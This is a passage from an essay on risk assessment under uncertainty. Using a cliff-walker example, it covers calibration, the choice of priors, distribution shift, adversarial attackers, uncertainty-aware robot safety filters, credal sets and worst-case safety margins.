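The cases needn't be of the same kind, which is useful for catastrophes. The machine that will start only once had a 2% probability of destroying the building, but that wasn't an objective chance if the danger came from an unknown material. Still, if the engineers give 2% to each of 1,000 unrelated one-off dangers, about 20 should end in disaster, even if every outcome was settled in advance. Dawid says that intermediate probabilities can be valid in a deterministic world, relative to information that leaves out the facts that determine the outcome.

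I think this defence succeeds for a single decision by someone who has a good record and no way to learn more. But the record is evidence about the assessor, not about any particular threshold. According to *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020), calibration measures average performance and guarantees nothing about an individual prediction. Dawid's result has the same limit. Changing any finite number of forecasts does not affect calibration in the infinite long run, so an assessor could change the forecast for every reactor on Earth to zero and still count as calibrated.

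Small risks are also hard to test, as with the aviation targets, and the assessor has to survive the mistakes. An insurer can compile a record of falls from other people's walks, but a walker who relies on personal experience will have no falls to check.

### Where the prior comes from

One objection is that the average depends on a prior that the walker can't justify. Suppose a second walker agrees that the map error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m but thinks it follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. At 1 m from the drawn edge the two walkers nearly agree, since the first puts the risk at 2.3% and the second at 3.0%. At 2 m their estimates are 0.003% and 0.17%, which differ by a factor of 55.

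The smoothness also depends on the prior. The steepest slope is 0.8 per metre for the normal distribution and 1.4 for the Laplace. If a third walker has two maps that place the edge 30 cm apart, and is sure that one of them is exactly right, the assessed risk jumps at both mapped edges and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

In some deterministic systems, such as the wheel of fortune, the prior hardly matters because the outcomes alternate in bands. Gallow gives the further example of a coin that starts tails up, leaves the hand with upward speed U and rotates at a rate A. By the time the hand catches it at the same height, it has turned through 2AU/g degrees, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It lands heads if that angle is between 90 and 270 degrees, tails between 270 and 450, and so on. As with the wheel, almost any reasonable prior gives a probability of heads close to one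 half. A defender can't apply this reasoning to the walker, because a single edge has no alternating bands.

A better reply is that the walkers can test their priors on cliffs already surveyed. With enough cliffs, they could tell from the frequency of errors above 2 m which of them was closer to the truth. But such errors are rare, so the walkers would have the least evidence about the cases where the answer matters most.

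A walker's own confidence doesn't settle the matter either. A Bayesian forecaster is always certain of being calibrated in the long run, whatever the prior. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) examines whether that certainty is rational. The first two walkers would both be certain of their calibration, but at most one of them can be right about how often the map is wrong by more than 2 m. Plaut and colleagues mention the more basic requirement that the prior include the true world or a close approximation to it. They don't rely on Bayesian inference in their paper, mainly because it is hard to compute in complex environments, but they consider it a possible alternative to local generalization.

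### When the worlds are different

Another objection is that the walker may meet different worlds from the ones in the average. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, separates the probability law that an assessor uses, Q, from the law that governs what happens, P. Beliefs are coherent if the forecast p_t for the next outcome X satisfies

p_t = E_Q[X_{t+1} | information at time t].

A claim about real-world frequencies requires the same equation to hold with P in place of Q, which coherence alone can't guarantee.

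Suppose the walker estimated the standard deviation of 0.5 m from granite cliffs and now walks on chalk, which crumbles, so the map's errors have a standard deviation of 1 m. At 1 m from the drawn edge, the walker still calculates a risk of 2.3%, but on 16% of such cliffs the line is already beyond the real edge. Nothing in the calculation would alert the walker to the problem.

Lu recommends that anyone who makes a claim about reliability state both laws if they differ, the information behind the forecasts, and what stays fixed under repetition. This is good advice. For the walker, it would mean writing "granite cliffs only" next to the 2.3%, which would make the assumption easier to check but wouldn't ensure that it is true.

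An agent's own choices can also make the worlds unrepresentative. If a map leaves out a few chasms, the routes that cross them look like shortcuts, so a planner that searches for the shortest route will pick them far more often than a random choice would. If the planner uses only information that the assessor has already taken into account, an assessor who passes Dawid's strongest test remains calibrated on the chosen routes, but one who ignored the lengths of the routes would not remain calibrated.

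### When an opponent chooses

An opponent can do more damage because its choice may depend on the forecast. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* describes nature as an adversary trying to spoil a forecaster's calibration. If it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, a forecaster who issues predictable numbers can never be calibrated. Lu cites a result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who randomises can achieve calibration in the long run even against arbitrary sequences. That guarantee covers the average over many forecasts, so it offers little protection against an opponent who needs only one fatal case.

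Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with human opponents. An attacker can strike target A, with a 30% probability of success, or target B, with a 60% probability. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting them to 200,000 at either target. The attacker always chooses the target where success seems more likely.

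On the defender's figures, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect B heavily. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work. If research on B shows that it would fail, the attacker switches to A. The expected number of deaths then depends on how much the attacker can learn:

| What the attacker can find out | B heavily protected | Both lightly protected | A heavily protected |
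| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 | 600,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 | 612,000 |
| Whether A and B would each succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 | 450,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both would succeed.) The 30% and 60% can be perfectly calibrated in all three rows. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss across the cases that the defender can't rule out, which here means protecting both targets lightly. This caution leads to an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing.

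### Knowledge makes the curve steeper

Even without an opponent, and with a prior that everyone accepts, the Lipschitz constant L of the assessed risk changes as the walker learns. If a survey reduces the standard deviation of the edge's position from 0.5 m to 0.5 cm, L, the steepest slope of the risk, rises from 0.8 to 80 per metre. The assessed risk then rises from 16% to 84% as the walker moves from 0.5 cm before the surveyed edge to 0.5 cm beyond it. If L were still 0.8 per metre, the bound would allow a change of only 0.8 percentage points over that distance.

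So no fixed L is both valid and useful throughout learning. If the walker uses 80 from the start, the bound allows the risk to rise by 80 percentage points per centimetre, even while the map is poor and the true change is at most 0.8. If the walker uses 0.8, the bound fails once the survey arrives.

The slope at a fixed point behaves differently. The slope of the assessed risk at x is the probability density that the walker gives to an edge at x. Averaged over everything the survey might find, the new density equals the old one:

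E[f(x | survey)] = f(x).

Dawid's point about experts, applied to a very short stretch of ground, implies that the expected slope at any fixed point stays the same.

At the line where the old map shows the edge, the slope before the survey is 0.8 per metre. There is a 97.6% chance that the survey will place the edge more than about 1.5 cm from this line, in which case the slope at the line falls, usually to almost zero. In the remaining 2.4% of cases, the edge is closer and the slope rises to an average of 33 per metre. The average over both cases is still 0.8, since 0.024 × 33 ≈ 0.8.

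Knowledge thus flattens the curve at most places and makes it very steep at a few. L has to bound the slope at the steepest place, so it rises to 80 whatever the survey finds.

A smooth risk curve is no advantage if the walker can get it by discarding information about where the edge is. Throwing the survey away would bring back the smaller L, and the resulting forecasts could still pass Dawid's tests relative to the information in the old map. But the edge would be in the same place, and to keep the risk of a fall at one in a million, the walker would have to stay 2.4 m from the drawn edge instead of 2.4 cm from the surveyed one.

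### What the agent knows and the evaluator doesn't

So far the walker has both assessed the risk and taken it. Often these roles belong to different people, or to a person and a machine. Suppose 100 routes lead across a mountain and exactly one is fatal. An evaluator who has no idea which one gives each route a risk of 1%. If we number the routes and plot this risk, the curve is flat, so its Lipschitz constant is zero.

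An agent is about to choose a route. If its choice is independent of which route is fatal, the evaluator's 1% is right for the trip as a whole, even if the agent strongly prefers some routes. The calculation is

Σ P(agent takes route i) × 1/100 = 1/100.

If the agent knows which route is fatal, its chance of taking that route is no longer 1%. It will never take the route if it wants to get across, and it will always take it if it wants to crash, or if it wants something found only on that route and doesn't mind crashing.

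The evaluator should then ask about the agent's aims instead of counting routes. If the agent is of the second kind with probability q, the assessed risk is q. With q = 5%, the risk is 5% whether there are 100 routes or 1,000, whereas an evaluator who only counts routes would lower the figure from 1% to 0.1%. Adding safe routes reduces the risk from an ignorant agent but not from one that knows where the danger is and seeks it out.

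Brown and Cox show with invented data how an evaluator's figures can even point the wrong way. The defender has records of two types of attack, but only the attackers know which of them were made by elite members:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attackers, as the defender sees them | 46% | 11% |
| Elite members | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary members | 5% | 10% |

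The defender concludes that type A is the greater weakness, but type B succeeds about twice as often for each group of attackers. Type A looks more successful only because elite members made most of those attacks. If the defender strengthens the defences against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that analysts can't condition on knowledge they don't have. This is true, but an evaluator can still assign a probability that the agent has such knowledge, as with q above. Brown and Cox accept that one can model what an attacker might learn. They mainly object to analysts who skip this step and assign probabilities directly to the attacks.

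### Keeping two signals apart

An ideal Bayesian's assessed risk already includes any doubt about the estimate. A trained neural network may estimate a low risk with high confidence for a situation unlike anything in its training data. Some engineers therefore have the system output a second number that measures how poorly the data support the estimate.

Shithil and Liu (2026) tested this in *SEVI* on robots that learn by trial and error. Before each action, a network estimates the risk of a future safety violation and its own epistemic uncertainty about that estimate. If either exceeds its threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and moves the robot away from danger. They trained this policy beforehand on demonstrations of people steering the robot out of near-failures.

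The robots had three tasks: pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, carrying a nut to a peg, and inserting a USB connector without touching forbidden parts of a motherboard. The first two were simulated and the third used a real robot arm. The table compares the average number of unsafe events per training run:

| Task | Gate on predicted risk only | Gate on risk and uncertainty | Reduction |
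| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block | 234 | 154 | 34% |
| Nut | 360 | 310 | 14% |
| USB connector | 32 | 15 | 53% |
| All three | 626 | 479 | 23.5% |

Using both signals also led to 31.1% fewer unsafe events than using uncertainty alone. Some of the improvement over the risk-only gate may come from having a second reason to intervene. But the robots also did better at their tasks, completing 83% of USB insertions instead of 66%, so the interventions were probably well chosen. In a separate test, Shithil and Liu trained the network on more examples from the same region and its uncertainty estimate fell, as a measure of ignorance should.

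This is good evidence for separating the signals, but it doesn't show that a robot can avoid catastrophe this way. With unfamiliar objects and cable layouts, the network detected only 57% of the unsafe USB attempts. Shithil and Liu don't guarantee zero violations, and 15 violations in a three-hour session would be far too many if any were irreparable.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) separate randomness from ignorance at an earlier stage. Their filter uses several neural networks to predict where a robot could end up, and includes only the estimated random noise in these predictions. A separate rule handles ignorance by keeping the robot out of regions where the networks disagree too much. They report substantially safer exploration than with earlier neural-network filters, although the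 version they tested simplifies the one in their proofs.

Their rule requires the random share of the total variance to be high enough. In one dimension, for a walker with both gusts and a map error, that share is

s_gust² / (s_gust² + s_map²).

With gusts of 0.3 m and a map error of 0.4 m, gusts account for 36% of the variance. If the gusts grow to 2 m and the map error stays the same, their share rises to 96%, and the walker may now pass the test. The rule therefore limits ignorance relative to the noise, not its size in metres. That may be reasonable when the filter also allows for the noise, but a designer who cares about an unknown edge should probably limit the map error directly.

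### Gathering information, sets of priors and margins

Once the walker recognises that the uncertainty comes from ignorance, they can deal with it in several ways. Suppose the walker wants an assessed risk of at most one in a thousand, and the mapmaker guarantees that the map is never wrong by more than 3 m.

| Response | Where the walker can go |
| --- | --- |
| Trust the normal prior | Up to 1.5 m from the drawn edge |
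| Use both the normal and the Laplace prior and take the higher risk | Up to 2.2 m from the drawn edge |
| Allow for the worst possible map error | Up to 3 m from the drawn edge |
| Survey first, to within 0.5 cm | Up to 1.5 cm from the surveyed edge |

The survey opens up the most ground, so gathering information is usually the best response if it is safe and affordable. But Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change the decision, and someone who only wants to walk 10 m inland has no use for a survey.

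When more information isn't available, using a set of priors protects against relying on a single wrong one. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated driver who can take a long, safe detour or a shortcut through three hazardous cells. About 27% of shortcut drives end in a crash, which is consistent with a 10% risk in each cell. The shortcut is still better on average, but a risk-averse driver who knew the odds would take the detour.

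The driver has to estimate the odds from a few observations of each hazardous cell. If five observations include no crash, the best single estimate of the crash probability is zero, and a risk-averse driver who relies on it takes the short cut. Yet a 10% hazard produces no crash in five observations 59% of the time. A risk-averse driver who considers a set of plausible probabilities avoids the short cut before seeing any crash. With enough data, both drivers avoid it.

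How cautious this makes the walker depends on the size of the set of priors. *Safe Probability* (2016) describes sets ranging from a single prior to one that includes, for each possible world, a prior that puts all its weight on that world. If the walker uses the largest set and adopts the highest risk that any prior in it gives, the risk is 1 wherever the walker might already be past the edge and 0 everywhere else. The smooth curve becomes a step again, at the nearest place the walker thinks the edge could be, so a set of priors can end up acting as a worst-case margin.

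Only the margin in the table's third row guarantees safety for every cliff position the mapmaker's promise allows. The guarantee requires no probabilities, but it depends on the promised limit on the map's error. Without that limit, the walker could be sure of avoiding the cliff only by staying at home.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines a worst-case margin with gathering information. Its agent starts with a few policies that it knows are safe, and chooses among them the ones whose results it is least sure about, because it learns the most from them. It judges a policy's safety by the highest expected cost under any model that still fits the data. The agent takes the worst case over what it doesn't know and averages only over real noise in the environment, which is new at every step.

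To add an untried policy to the safe set, the agent compares it with a similar one that it already knows to be safe. The allowance it makes for the difference includes the term

L_f·‖π′(s) − π(s)‖ / σ,

where the numerator limits how far apart the two policies' actions can push the next state, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. (The term has a maximum of 1.) When σ is large, the noise largely blurs the difference between the two policies, and the agent can move on to new ones. As σ shrinks, it has to take smaller and smaller steps. With no noise at all, any difference in the actions counts as the worst possible outcome, and the agent can't use this comparison to add a policy that acts differently, however uncertain it is about the world.
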